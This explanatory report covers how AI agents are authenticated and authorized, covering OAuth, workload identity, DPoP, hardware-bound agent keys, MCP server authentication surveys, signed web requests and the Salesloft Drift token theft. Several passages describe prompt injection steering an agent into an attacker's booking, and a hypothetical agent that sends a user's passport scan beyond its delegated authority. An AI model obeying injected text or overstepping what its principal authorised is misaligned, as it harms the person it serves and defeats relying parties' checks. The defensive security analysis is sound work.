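# Trust in AI agents: authentication, delegation and securing the agent itself

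## What establishing trust meant before AI agents, and what they change

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools or other online services, with limited supervision. Agents read mail, query company databases, run code and buy things. Nearly every such action requires a service to accept or refuse a request. Services decide using methods that engineers designed before agents existed, for people at keyboards and for programs that follow the same steps on every run. The service that decides is called the *relying party*, and the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*.

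Suppose Maya is going to a conference. She tells her AI assistant to book the trip for at most $900 and closes her laptop. The assistant books the flight itself and passes the hotel search to a second agent, run by a travel company. Some hours later, a hotel's booking system receives a request for three nights at $210 a night, with Maya's card as payment.

The hotel has reason to ask who is sending this request, and establishing that is *authentication*. It also needs to know on whose authority the sender acts, and whether that authority covers a $630 charge. Deciding what a requester may do is *authorization*. Maya cares most about whether this room, on these dates, is what she wanted. That question has no standard name, and before agents it rarely needed its own mechanism, because someone who had logged in, picked a room and pressed the button presumably wanted the room.

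### Passwords, keys and tokens

A *credential* is data that a requester presents to support a claim about its identity or authority. The most familiar one is the password. An *API key* does much the same job for software: a service issues a long random string to a developer, and the developer's program sends that string with every call. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.)

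API keys are convenient, but security specialists dislike them. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a draft design for agent access, argues that if people must copy a secret to wherever the software runs, someone will eventually copy it to the wrong place. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an antipattern for agents because they tend to be long-lived, are awkward to replace and don't identify who is using them. Companies still use them for agents, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure from another publication that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys.

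Public-key signatures remove the need to send a secret. The requester's software generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it can show to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a particular message. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature fits that message, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail. The relying party learns that the holder of the private key signed this request, and an eavesdropper cannot use what they intercept to sign a different one. The check does not establish whose key it is, so somebody still has to vouch for the link between the key and a name.

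Most online services also use tokens, credentials that a server issues after an earlier check so that the requester doesn't have to repeat it at every step. A *bearer token* works for whoever holds it, like a cloakroom ticket. A thief who copies the token that Maya's assistant uses at the airline can use it too, until it expires or the airline withdraws it. *Proof of possession* addresses this by tying the token to a key. The presenter must sign each request with that key, so a copied token is useless by itself.

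Some programs act for no particular person. A nightly payroll job, for instance, usually runs under a *service account*, which belongs to the program and carries permissions that an administrator chose in advance. This suits a job whose needs change once a year, but it suits Maya's assistant less well because the assistant works for Maya one moment and another customer the next.

### How OAuth lets a program act for a person

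Letting an outside program into an account used to mean giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can't limit how long that access lasts. To revoke one program's access, the owner has to change the password, which locks out all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposes the password and all the data it protects.

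OAuth replaces the shared password with a token made for the purpose. Hardt's 2012 specification is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers agree on many of the internet's technical rules. It gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. The four roles in that example also fit Maya's flight.

| Role in OAuth | Printing photos | Booking the flight |
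|---|---|---|
| User (formally, the resource owner) | The owner of the photos | Maya |
| Client | The printing service | Maya's assistant |
| Authorization server | A login server that the photo site trusts | The airline's login server |
| Resource server | The photo-sharing site | The airline's booking system |

In the most common form of the exchange, the assistant sends Maya's browser to the airline's login server. She logs in there, so her password never reaches the assistant, and she approves the access the assistant requested. The login server sends her browser back to the assistant with a code. The assistant presents the code, identifies itself as a client, and receives an access token. It then attaches the token to each request, and the booking system checks the token before acting on the request.

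An access token covers a set of actions and resources, called its *scope*, and expires after a limited time. The login server may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can use to get new access tokens with the same or a narrower scope. This lets a program keep using Maya's account while she sleeps. OAuth requires her attention only when she first grants access, and she or the program's developer has to know then what access the program will need.

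Agents reach services through newer protocols that sit on top of this machinery. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources in a consistent format. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other so they can pass on tasks. Maya's assistant might use MCP to reach the airline and A2A to reach the travel company's agent. The initial design of MCP had no authentication, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards. MCP's developers have since adopted OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth that is still unfinished. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt published another draft of *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* in September 2026, and their working group plans to submit it for approval in December.

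### What agents break

Maya was looking at the screen when she approved the assistant's access at the airline. Suppose the fare she wanted sells out at two in the morning, and a cheaper one turns up at a carrier where she has never given the assistant access. A refresh token can keep the old grant alive overnight, but it can't create a grant at a new company. Hardt's AAuth draft describes this situation as normal for agents, which need authorization decisions in the middle of a task, long after the user started them. A prompt on Maya's phone would solve the problem if she were awake, but prompts work less well as their number grows, because South expects people to face thousands of authorization requests and start approving them by reflex. Maya could instead approve everything at the outset, but that would give the assistant authority that it may never need and that an attacker could use.

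Approving all access at the outset would be less of a problem if someone could list in advance what access the task needs. Developers of ordinary software can do this. The developer of a flight-tracking app knows which airline services the code calls, registers with each one and requests only the scopes those calls need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts conventional distributed systems, where code fixes the pattern of calls, with agents, which decide what to do at run time from text that mixes instructions with outside information. Maya's assistant may decide that flights cost too much and look at trains, or give up on hotels and try an apartment site. Each option involves different companies and discloses different facts about her, and permission for one does not necessarily cover another.

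This complicates *least privilege*, the security principle that a program should hold only the authority its task requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Web browsers are a partial precedent because they also contact sites their makers have never heard of, but a person chooses most of those sites.

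The hotel has a different problem because Maya gave the task to her assistant, which passed it to the travel company's agent, which then sent a request to the hotel's booking system. OAuth is designed for one user and one client, and it handles the single step between them well. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service along the way trace the authority back to the person who gave it. The hotel may see only a customer called "travel company", with Maya's name typed into a form.

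Even a short chain can appear in records under one name. If the assistant uses Maya's own login at the airline, the airline's records show that Maya bought the ticket. South reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own. This is usually called *impersonation*, as opposed to *delegation*, where the agent has stated authority and keeps an identity distinct from the principal's. If Maya later disputes the charge, the airline has no record showing whether she or her software made the purchase.

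The assistant's identity is also less definite than a person's. Its operator may run hundreds of copies of the same model with the same instructions, each for a different customer, and many of them keep no memory between sessions. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone who can copy a key or a packaged program can make a duplicate that cryptographic checks can't distinguish from the original. A relying party may therefore know which assistant sent a request but not which running copy of it.

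Suppose the identity problems are solved. The hotel can verify that the request comes from Maya's assistant, by way of the travel company, and that Maya has authorised hotel bookings within her budget. The assistant then books three non-refundable nights in the wrong month, and every check passes. Otsuka and colleagues point out that current methods authenticate the token or certificate an agent carries, which has no effect on what the model will do next. A correctly authenticated agent can go beyond what it was authorised to do a moment after the check, because the model invents a tool call or because a web page it reads contains an attacker's instructions (*prompt injection*).

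Even before AI agents, a valid login didn't guarantee that the account holder wanted the resulting action, because passwords could be stolen and programs had bugs. But a stolen password is a failure of authentication, with familiar defences, and a programmer who can reproduce a bug can usually fix it. When an agent books the wrong month, no password has been stolen, and the same instruction might produce the right month on the next attempt.

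Part of the problem is the instruction itself. When a person presses "Book" beside a named room at a stated price, the click records a choice that anyone can audit later. South contrasts such clicks with free-form requests, which leave the agent to work out how much authority the person meant to give it. Maya's "at most $900" is easy to interpret because it is arithmetic, although the airline and the hotel each see only their own charge, so neither can check the total. Deciding whether a cheap room an hour from the venue is acceptable takes judgement. Hardt argues that a policy engine, software that applies written rules, cannot decide whether a purchase such as a $10,000 flight for a weekend trip is reasonable. A simple price cap would catch that flight, so the argument is stronger for purchases under the cap, like Maya's distant hotel.

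Zhou and Zhang observe that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its delegated authority. The assistant could send a scan of Maya's passport to a price-comparison site and then book her an excellent trip for $850. Maya would see only the booking and would not know that the scan had been sent.

### Whether existing standards are enough

People who write these standards disagree about how much needs replacing. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, treat an agent as a *workload*, the industry's word for a running piece of software. They say it needs an identifier, a credential tied to a key and, when it acts for somebody, a grant from that person. They think existing standards and a few emerging ones can supply these, and that many of the new agent schemes reinvent what is already there. An IETF working group has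 adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption commits the group to working on the text but does not make it a standard. The NIST project that Booth and colleagues propose also starts from existing standards, but it concentrates on agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would not cover the hotel's problem with an unfamiliar agent.

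Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0, now thinks that agents need a new protocol. GitHub does not recognize a client identifier issued by Google, so an agent that discovers services while working must register separately with each one and has no identity that it can use across them. His draft gives every agent a signing key that any service can check without prior registration. The draft is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF. Otsuka and colleagues go further, arguing that identity for agents must be designed from first principles because a person's body, continuous life and legal standing have no counterpart in software.

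South's position lies between these and is probably the easiest to defend at present. South argues that OAuth works well where one organisation controls both the login system and the tools and the user is present, but that it may fall short once agents cross between organisations or carry on after the user has left. OAuth therefore suits an employer's assistant that looks up Maya's travel allowance, but it may not be enough for the handover to the travel company's agent.

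Despite these differences, both camps reject API keys, want credentials tied to cryptographic keys, and lack an automatic way to tell whether Maya wanted the room. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the task into a list of permissions before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't say how. If Zhou and Zhang are right that the plan is often incomplete at that stage, the list will often be wrong. Hardt sends such judgements to a supervisor, which may be Maya at a consent screen or another AI system that she must trust to decide on her behalf.

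## How an agent proves which agent it is

The hotel's booking system has received a request for Maya's room, and the hotel wants to know which agent sent it. The company that operates her assistant could truthfully name the model, the product, one process on a rented server, or the session that Maya opened that evening. The hotel can conclude different things from each answer.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish several of these levels. A *model* is a file of trained numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash, a short string that changes if the file changes, but two companies running the same weights get the same hash. Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended uses and test results, but there is no cryptographic link between a running model and its card. A *deployment* combines a model with instructions, tools and credentials,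 usually under a product name. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity weaknesses at this level, because an attacker can inject instructions or steal credentials without touching the model. A *running instance* is one execution of that deployment on one machine. An identity could also refer to the *session*, a single conversation or task, or to the *operator*, the company that runs the software.

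| What the identifier names | If someone copies the agent | If the operator switches to a new model | If hundreds run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The copy has the same identifier | The identifier should change | All share one identifier |
| Deployment | The copy can use the same name unless the service checks a key | The name usually stays the same | All share one identifier |
| Running instance | The copy needs an identity of its own | The name may stay the same, depending on what the issuer checks | Each can have its own |
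| Session | The copy starts a session of its own | A session already under way may keep its identifier | Each has its own |
| Operator | The copy may belong to someone else | Nothing changes | All share one operator |

The most useful level of identity depends on what the relying party wants to do. If one copy of the assistant starts sending nonsense bookings, the hotel needs to identify that copy, because blocking the whole deployment would block every customer of the product. If Maya disputes a charge, the session matters more, because it connects the request to her instructions. The operator's identity tells the hotel whom to bill or sue. A company that tested the assistant before letting it into its systems has a harder problem, because the model may change while the product name stays the same, and the test results applied to the old model.

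Something similar already happens with the MCP servers through which agents reach their tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of each entry. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 4.2% had moved to a different host while keeping their registry identity. The protocol doesn't alert clients that installed the server before the move. Developers change hosts for ordinary reasons, so the 4.2% isn't a count of attacks, but an agent that checks only the name can't tell an ordinary move from a hijacking.

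### How running software gets an identity

Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) and related work as the most mature option for authenticating agents. This approach identifies each running instance of an agent. SPIFFE is a set of open specifications for naming workloads and giving them credentials. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, a program that implements the specifications.

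A program needs a credential to prove its identity to the service that issues credentials. A developer can get around this by leaving a password in a file, but that is not much better than using an API key. SPIRE instead relies on evidence from the machine and its operating system. Suppose Maya's assistant runs in the operator's data centre and needs to call the operator's internal payment service.

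1. An administrator registers the assistant in advance. The registration entry, as SecureW2's *Workload Identity* explains, contains the name the assistant will receive, the properties a process must have to receive it (*selectors*), and the machine or SPIRE Agent that may obtain it.
2. The SPIRE Agent proves which machine it is on. Despite its name, this is an ordinary background program with no AI in it. A central SPIRE server checks evidence from the cloud provider, from a security chip, or from Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. If the evidence is good, the server gives the SPIRE Agent an identity document. This step is *node attestation*.
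3. The assistant starts and asks the SPIRE Agent for an identity, without presenting a password. It asks through a channel that exists only inside the machine, which, as KubeDojo's *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE* points out, makes it much harder for someone elsewhere on the network to intercept or fake the exchange.
4. The SPIRE Agent inspects the process that asked. Palo Alto Networks lists the kinds of property it can check, including the hash of the program file, the identifier of the packaged software image and the service account. This is *workload attestation*.
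5. If the properties match the registration entry, the assistant receives a short-lived signed document containing its name, called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). SPIRE replaces the document before it expires, and the assistant doesn't have to restart.

When the assistant calls the payment service, it presents the SVID and uses the matching private key to set up the connection. The payment service checks the SVID's signature to establish that the caller holds a key that SPIRE issued to a process with the registered properties. Nobody has to put a long-lived secret on the machine, and a stolen SVID soon expires.

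A SPIFFE name may not identify a single copy of an agent. The name consists of a *trust domain*, usually an organisation or one of its systems, followed by a path. KubeDojo's *SPIFFE/SPIRE* notes that on Kubernetes the path typically encodes a namespace, which is a subdivision of the system, and a service account. Hundreds of copies of the assistant can run under one service account, and they would then share a name. Otsuka and colleagues say workload identity can distinguish parallel copies of an agent, but this requires an administrator to register names specific enough to tell them apart.

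A change of model can also go unnoticed. Many agents are small programs that send text to a model on another company's servers. The hash covers only the program file, so the operator can switch to a different model, or load different instructions from a database, without changing anything SPIRE checked. Otsuka and colleagues say that workload identity authenticates the container but not its content. Attesting an agent's prompts, tools and memory requires additional mechanisms.

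The hotel still has no reason to accept documents from a trust domain it has never heard of. Agent registries and decentralised identifiers are attempts to solve this problem.

### Why a copied token fails without the key

An SVID can be either a signed token or a certificate with a private key. The token is convenient when a request passes through intermediaries, but like ordinary OAuth access tokens, it is a bearer token. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a 2023 IETF standard, adds a key check to OAuth tokens.

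Maya's assistant first generates a key pair. When it asks the airline's login server for an access token, it includes a signed message, the *DPoP proof*, which contains its public key. The login server ties a hash of that key to the token. The assistant then sends the token with every request, along with a new proof signed for that request alone. The new proof contains the public key, the type and address of the request, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token. The airline's booking system checks that the signature matches the public key, that the public key matches the hash tied to the token, and that the other details match the request.

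Suppose a thief finds the token in a log file. Sending the token alone fails because the booking system requires a proof. The thief can sign a proof with a new key pair, and the signature will be valid, but the hash of the thief's public key won't match the hash tied to the token. If the log also contains one of the assistant's old proofs, the thief can try replaying it, but it works only for the same type of request to the same address, and only for a short time. A booking system that stores the identifiers of recent proofs will reject the replay even within those limits.

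This protection depends on where the assistant keeps the private key. If the key is in a file beside the token, a thief who copies the folder gets both, and the booking system can't distinguish the thief from the assistant. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, says only that DPoP mitigates many token-theft scenarios, which seems right.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from hundreds of companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat product that the software firm Salesloft sells for use on company websites. Drift's customers had connected it to other services, most importantly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

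Google's threat intelligence group and the security firm Mandiant investigated the attack. Their report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the main campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker ran queries that counted each company's accounts, users and support cases, exported large volumes of records, and then searched them for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. The investigators found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, which had accepted valid tokens from the attacker.

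The break-in had started months earlier. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports Mandiant's finding that the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, which stores source code, between March and June 2025. The attacker later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took customers' OAuth tokens. When Salesloft published this in September, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub or moved from there to Amazon. Mandiant's closing summary gives part of the explanation. The attacker used personal access tokens, which let developers' scripts reach GitHub, to look for more secrets, and also copied secrets stored in the software's settings.

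SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) concludes that Salesloft made its Amazon environment only as safe as its GitHub account by keeping deployment secrets in GitHub. Salesloft's customers had a similar dependency without realising it. They thought of Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce, but Salesloft held the tokens, so a break-in at Salesloft exposed their Salesforce data too.

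Salesloft told customers which network addresses Drift used and asked them to treat any successful Drift login from another address as suspicious. The attacker's known addresses included exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. The tokens evidently worked from there as well as from Drift's own servers, so checking the token alone did not expose the theft. A customer could have detected it by comparing addresses.

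DPoP might have stopped this theft, depending on where Drift would have stored the keys. An attacker who could read tokens from Drift's Amazon environment could probably have read key files there too. Keys stored in secure hardware would have been harder to take. The attacker could still have used the hardware to sign requests, but only while inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft might have noticed.

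Static keys made the clean-up harder. Salesloft could centrally invalidate the affected tokens for customers who had connected through OAuth, but customers who had connected Drift to other applications with API keys had to revoke the key in each application themselves.

Nobody had to trick a model in the Drift incident, and the stolen credentials would have been just as useful if Drift had not been an AI product. NIST expects agents to make this old weakness more common, because teams under pressure to get an agent working give it a long-lived key and leave the key in a configuration file or a log. The key also often far outlasts the agent, which may exist only for the few minutes a task takes while its key works for months.

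### Agent Authenticator: a passkey for software

For people, the industry's answer to stolen passwords is the passkey, a key pair made for one site. The private key typically stays in the secure hardware of a phone or laptop. The browser determines which site's key to use, so a convincing copy of the airline's website gets nothing that works at the real one. But a passkey requires a person to touch a sensor or look at a camera at each login, so an assistant can't use one while Maya sleeps.

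*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes an equivalent for agents. A background program, separate from the agent, holds the keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. The design treats the model and every process it starts as untrusted, so none of them ever has the private key.

The *runtime*, the software that launches the agent and manages its network connections, reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection and supplies it for each signature. The model can request a login, but it can't choose which site the signature is valid for. If a malicious web page tricks Maya's assistant into trying to log in at a fake airline, the authenticator has no key for that address, so the fake airline gets no usable signature.

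Registration with the real airline starts when the airline sends a random number. The authenticator generates a key pair for that airline alone and produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of how the hardware protects the key. The attestation includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. Maya then reads a plain-language draft of what the agent may do and signs it with her own passkey, creating what Ganesan calls a *mandate*. The airline checks the attestation and Maya's signature, then stores the agent's public key as a separate credential on her account. It can later revoke that credential without affecting her own login.

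Airlines and hotels are unlikely to want to learn every chip maker's attestation format, so the authenticator reduces the evidence to one of four assurance levels:

| Level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| 0 | In ordinary software |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity |
| 2 | In dedicated secure hardware, on a machine whose other software is not isolated |
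| 3 | In protected hardware that also isolates the agent's code |

A hotel could then accept searches at level 1 and require level 2 for a booking.

The authenticator signs routine requests if they fall within the mandate. Riskier actions need *step-up* approval. The authenticator sends a summary of the exact action to Maya's phone, and her passkey signs only that action. The service also checks a counter that must rise with every signature. If it doesn't rise, someone may have cloned the credential, so the service revokes it. If all the checks pass, the service issues a short-lived access token that DPoP binds to the agent's key.

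Re-attestation means collecting the evidence about the machine again. In Ganesan's design, a failed re-attestation revokes the credential and warns other connected systems. The paper does not specify how often re-attestation should happen, which matters because an attacker who changes the machine just after one check can keep working until the next.

Passkeys, security chips and DPoP already exist, but Ganesan has not built a full authenticator and reports no measurements of speed, usability or security. The security analysis is informal. Ganesan works through five real incidents, including a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and judges that the design would have blocked that attack because the machines would have had no credentials on disk. This is plausible for services that had adopted the design. For other services,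 the authenticator would obtain conventional tokens through a broker and keep them away from the model, but a thief who got hold of those tokens could still use them elsewhere.

Ganesan acknowledges a weak point on laptops. Most desktop operating systems can't attest which process asked the hardware for a signature, so the authenticator must check in software that the request came from a process it launched. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. Step-up approval can also fail, as any prompt can, because Maya may be asleep or may have stopped reading prompts.

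### How MCP servers authenticate in practice

Most deployed systems use much weaker authentication than hardware-bound keys. The best measurement so far comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. When they sent each one the protocol's opening message, 7,973 replied as working MCP servers. They manually checked 100 of these and found that only one was not an MCP server.

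Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential. Another 29% relied on static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the team sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. However, one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, that exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The survey did not cover servers behind firewalls or on private networks, where authentication may be better or worse.

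Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% had no OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, which includes servers with static keys and those with no authentication. Padilla's sample is much smaller, and the 91.8% may overstate the problem because servers that require a login are harder to test. Padilla also found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, so any percentage describes only the servers online at the time.

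Whether a server requires authentication may depend more on its hosting platform than on its developer. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that no server hosted by the platform Smithery allowed access without authentication, against 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts all its hosted servers behind its own login system, so developers don't have to add authentication themselves. The study counts seven open servers, so the 35% appears to rest on only about twenty and is uncertain, but the login system is still a convincing explanation for the difference.

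A server can use OAuth to confirm that Maya logged in and still have no reliable way to identify the agent she is using. MCP clients are so varied that registering each one by hand is impractical. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised *dynamic client registration*, in which a program registers itself and immediately receives a client identifier. South warns that such open registration creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

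Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the servers that offer dynamic registration and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, was letting an anonymous program register any callback address, which is where the login server sends its code after the user approves. An attacker can register a client whose callback address is the attacker's own website and send Maya the login link. The link opens a genuine login page, and if she approves, her browser sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to her account. Twelve servers accepted a client identifier that nobody had registered, so an attacker could use the name of a familiar application.

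The team looked for these flaws only in servers with dynamic registration, so the result doesn't mean that every MCP server with OAuth is broken. The team also had to leave out 316 servers that it couldn't reach because of strict enterprise access controls, and these are presumably among the better defended. Still, the result shows that dynamic registration, which lets an unfamiliar agent connect quickly, usually came without a serious check on who was registering.

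### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose Maya's operator does everything well. The assistant has an attested workload identity, and its tokens are bound to keys held in hardware. The airline can then be fairly sure that the request came from something able to use the assistant's key, and perhaps that the registered software was running when the assistant received that key.

An attacker may be able to meet those conditions without stealing anything. If the registration entry requires only a certain namespace and service account, an attacker who starts a program under that account on a permitted machine will receive a genuine SVID in the assistant's name. Requiring a particular program hash makes this harder, but it doesn't help against someone who takes control of the assistant's process after the SPIRE Agent has inspected it, or against a dishonest administrator who can edit the registration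 entries. Short lifetimes limit how long a copied credential works, but they don't help much in these cases either. An attacker who stays inside the process receives each new credential as SPIRE issues it, so the airline continues to see a valid identity.

Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker who doesn't control the agent's process can still misuse any service the mandate permits by planting instructions in text the agent reads. If Maya's mandate covers hotel bookings and instructions on a web page lead the assistant to book the overpriced hotel the attacker wants, the assistant's software is unaltered and the authenticator still signs with the right key for the right address. If the attacker owns the hotel, it has no reason to refuse the booking.

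The same evidence would accompany an honest mistake, such as the three nights in the wrong month. Re-attesting the machine more often wouldn't catch the mistake, because nothing about the machine has changed. Step-up approval might catch it if the phone displays the dates and Maya reads them.

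## How an agent is recognised outside the organisation that runs it

Workload identity works well inside a company because the same administrators set up the agent, the system that issues its credentials and the services that check them. Maya's assistant loses that advantage when it deals with other organisations. Suppose it tries to book a small hotel near the conference through the hotel's own website. The hotel has never heard of the assistant or its operator, the two businesses share no login system, and neither will negotiate a contract over a $630 stay.

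Websites have long identified unfamiliar software, such as search engine crawlers, mostly by two rough signals. One is the *User-Agent*, a line of text in which the program names itself. The other is the network address, which the site can compare with a list published by the program's operator. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why neither is reliable. Any program can send any User-Agent, and an agent that drives a Chrome-like browser may have to present itself as Chrome for pages to display properly. Addresses are harder to fake, but many operators rent their servers, so an address may reveal more about the cloud provider than about the operator. An operator could instead agree a secret with each website, but that is practical only for a few partners.

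### Signing web requests

Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their protocol, usually called Web Bot Auth, has agents sign their requests using HTTP Message Signatures, an existing IETF standard for signing parts of a web request. For Maya's assistant it would work like this:

1. The operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key at a web address it controls, normally a standard location on its own domain.
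2. The assistant adds three headers to its request to the hotel. They contain the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the web address of the public key.
3. The hotel fetches the key from that address over an encrypted connection, or uses a copy it stored earlier.
4. The hotel checks that the signature fits the request and hasn't expired.
5. If it fits, the hotel can log, slow down, allow or block that web address, as it does with network addresses today.

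The agent's identifier is its web address rather than its key, so the operator can replace its keys and the hotel will still recognise the assistant.

The signature has to cover the web address of the key and either the name of the hotel's site or the full address of the page. If it covers only the site's name, it isn't tied to a particular request. Someone who obtains the assistant's headers, perhaps from a log at a company that handles the hotel's traffic, could then attach them to a different request to the same hotel until they expire. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which is still long enough for misuse.

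An agent can narrow its signature by also signing the page address and the type of request. Neither covers the body of the request, where a booking form usually carries the dates and the price. To protect those, the agent must also sign a hash of the body. Meunier and Major leave the hash optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and requiring it would make every agent hold back data it could otherwise send immediately. Leaving it optional makes sense for a crawler, but a hotel taking bookings should probably require it. The protocol lets a site refuse a request and ask for a new signature that covers more, including a number that works only once.

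A falsely labelled agent should fail the check. If a program that copies hotel prices claims to be Maya's assistant, the hotel fetches the operator's real keys and finds that none matches the signature. Meunier and Major describe an error in the hotel's software that would let the program through. The program first visits under its own web address, and the hotel stores its key. It then returns under the operator's web address but signs with its own key. If the hotel searches its stored keys without checking which web address each came from, it finds a match and blames the operator for what the program does. The operator can't detect this, because the hotel never contacts the operator's server, and can't stop it by changing its own keys.

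When an agent is new to a hotel, a successful check shows only that somebody holding a key published at that web address signed the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An attacker can buy a domain with a plausible name, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. If the hotel blocks that domain, the attacker can buy another. The protocol is for honest agents that want sites to remember them, so it becomes more useful as a hotel gains experience with an operator.

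An agent that doesn't sign its requests can still open the hotel's pages in an ordinary browser, logged in as Maya. The hotel can't identify it as an agent by the missing signature, because people's browsers don't sign requests either, and blocking all unsigned traffic would block Maya too. Signing also puts honest operators at a disadvantage, since site owners who don't want agents can easily refuse the ones that sign. Operators therefore need an incentive to sign, such as fewer challenges or faster access.

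The protocol partly covers the case where the travel company's agent makes the booking. Each party can add its own signature, and the travel company's signature can cover the assistant's. The signatures are evidence that both took part, but Meunier and Major say they don't express delegation or consent.

Some large companies already use Web Bot Auth although it is not yet a standard. Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts in May 2025, along with a working demonstration. An IETF working group has since adopted a merged version, which Meunier and Major published on 1 September 2026 as a working draft intended to become a standard. The group is behind schedule. It was due to send finished specifications to the IETF's reviewers by 30 April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog. According to the same post, Cloudflare already checks these signatures for its customers.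 It supports one signature algorithm, doesn't check the one-time numbers and recommends a signature lifetime of about a minute, much shorter than the draft's 24 hours. A small hotel that uses Cloudflare could benefit without writing any code. On the agents' side, OpenAI documented signing for its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Amazon added it that year to the browser it rents to agent developers. These examples don't show what share of agent traffic is signed.

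### Other ways to vouch for an agent

The hotel can't tell from a web address and a key what the agent is for. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an individual draft that accompanies Web Bot Auth, adds a machine-readable card that describes the agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. The operator supplies all of this information. A June revision of the draft reuses the vocabulary of OAuth client registration.

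The A2A protocol has a similar document for agents that accept work from others. The travel company publishes an *agent card* on its domain, listing its agent's name and skills, the address for requests and the login methods it accepts. Maya's assistant reads the card before handing over the hotel search. The company can sign the card so that readers can detect tampering and confirm that the claims on it came from the company. The assistant still has to check whether those claims are true, such as a claim to have the lowest hotel prices in the city.

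An *agent registry* puts a third party in charge of the list of agents. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has proposed an Agent Name Service tied to domains, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). In *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, the software vendor Permit.io says guidance from the US National Security Agency tells developers to keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse any identity or key outside it. This is sound advice for a company that can list every agent it runs, but a hotel that did the same on the open web would turn away customers whose agents were merely new. Whoever ran a widely used registry would also have considerable power over which agents could do business. Registry entries also go out of date. For example, Kraishan found MCP servers that had moved to another host under the same name.

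*Federation* is an agreement between organisations to accept each other's statements about who somebody is. It lets an employee use a work login on a supplier's website. Administrators on both sides exchange keys in advance, or both organisations rely on an authority that vouches for its members. NIST mentions an emerging specification, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, that builds on existing protocols to add this kind of capability. Federation would suit Maya's employer and the travel company it regularly uses. Setting it up would be too much work for one night at an unfamiliar hotel, unless the hotel belongs to a booking network that has already made the agreement.

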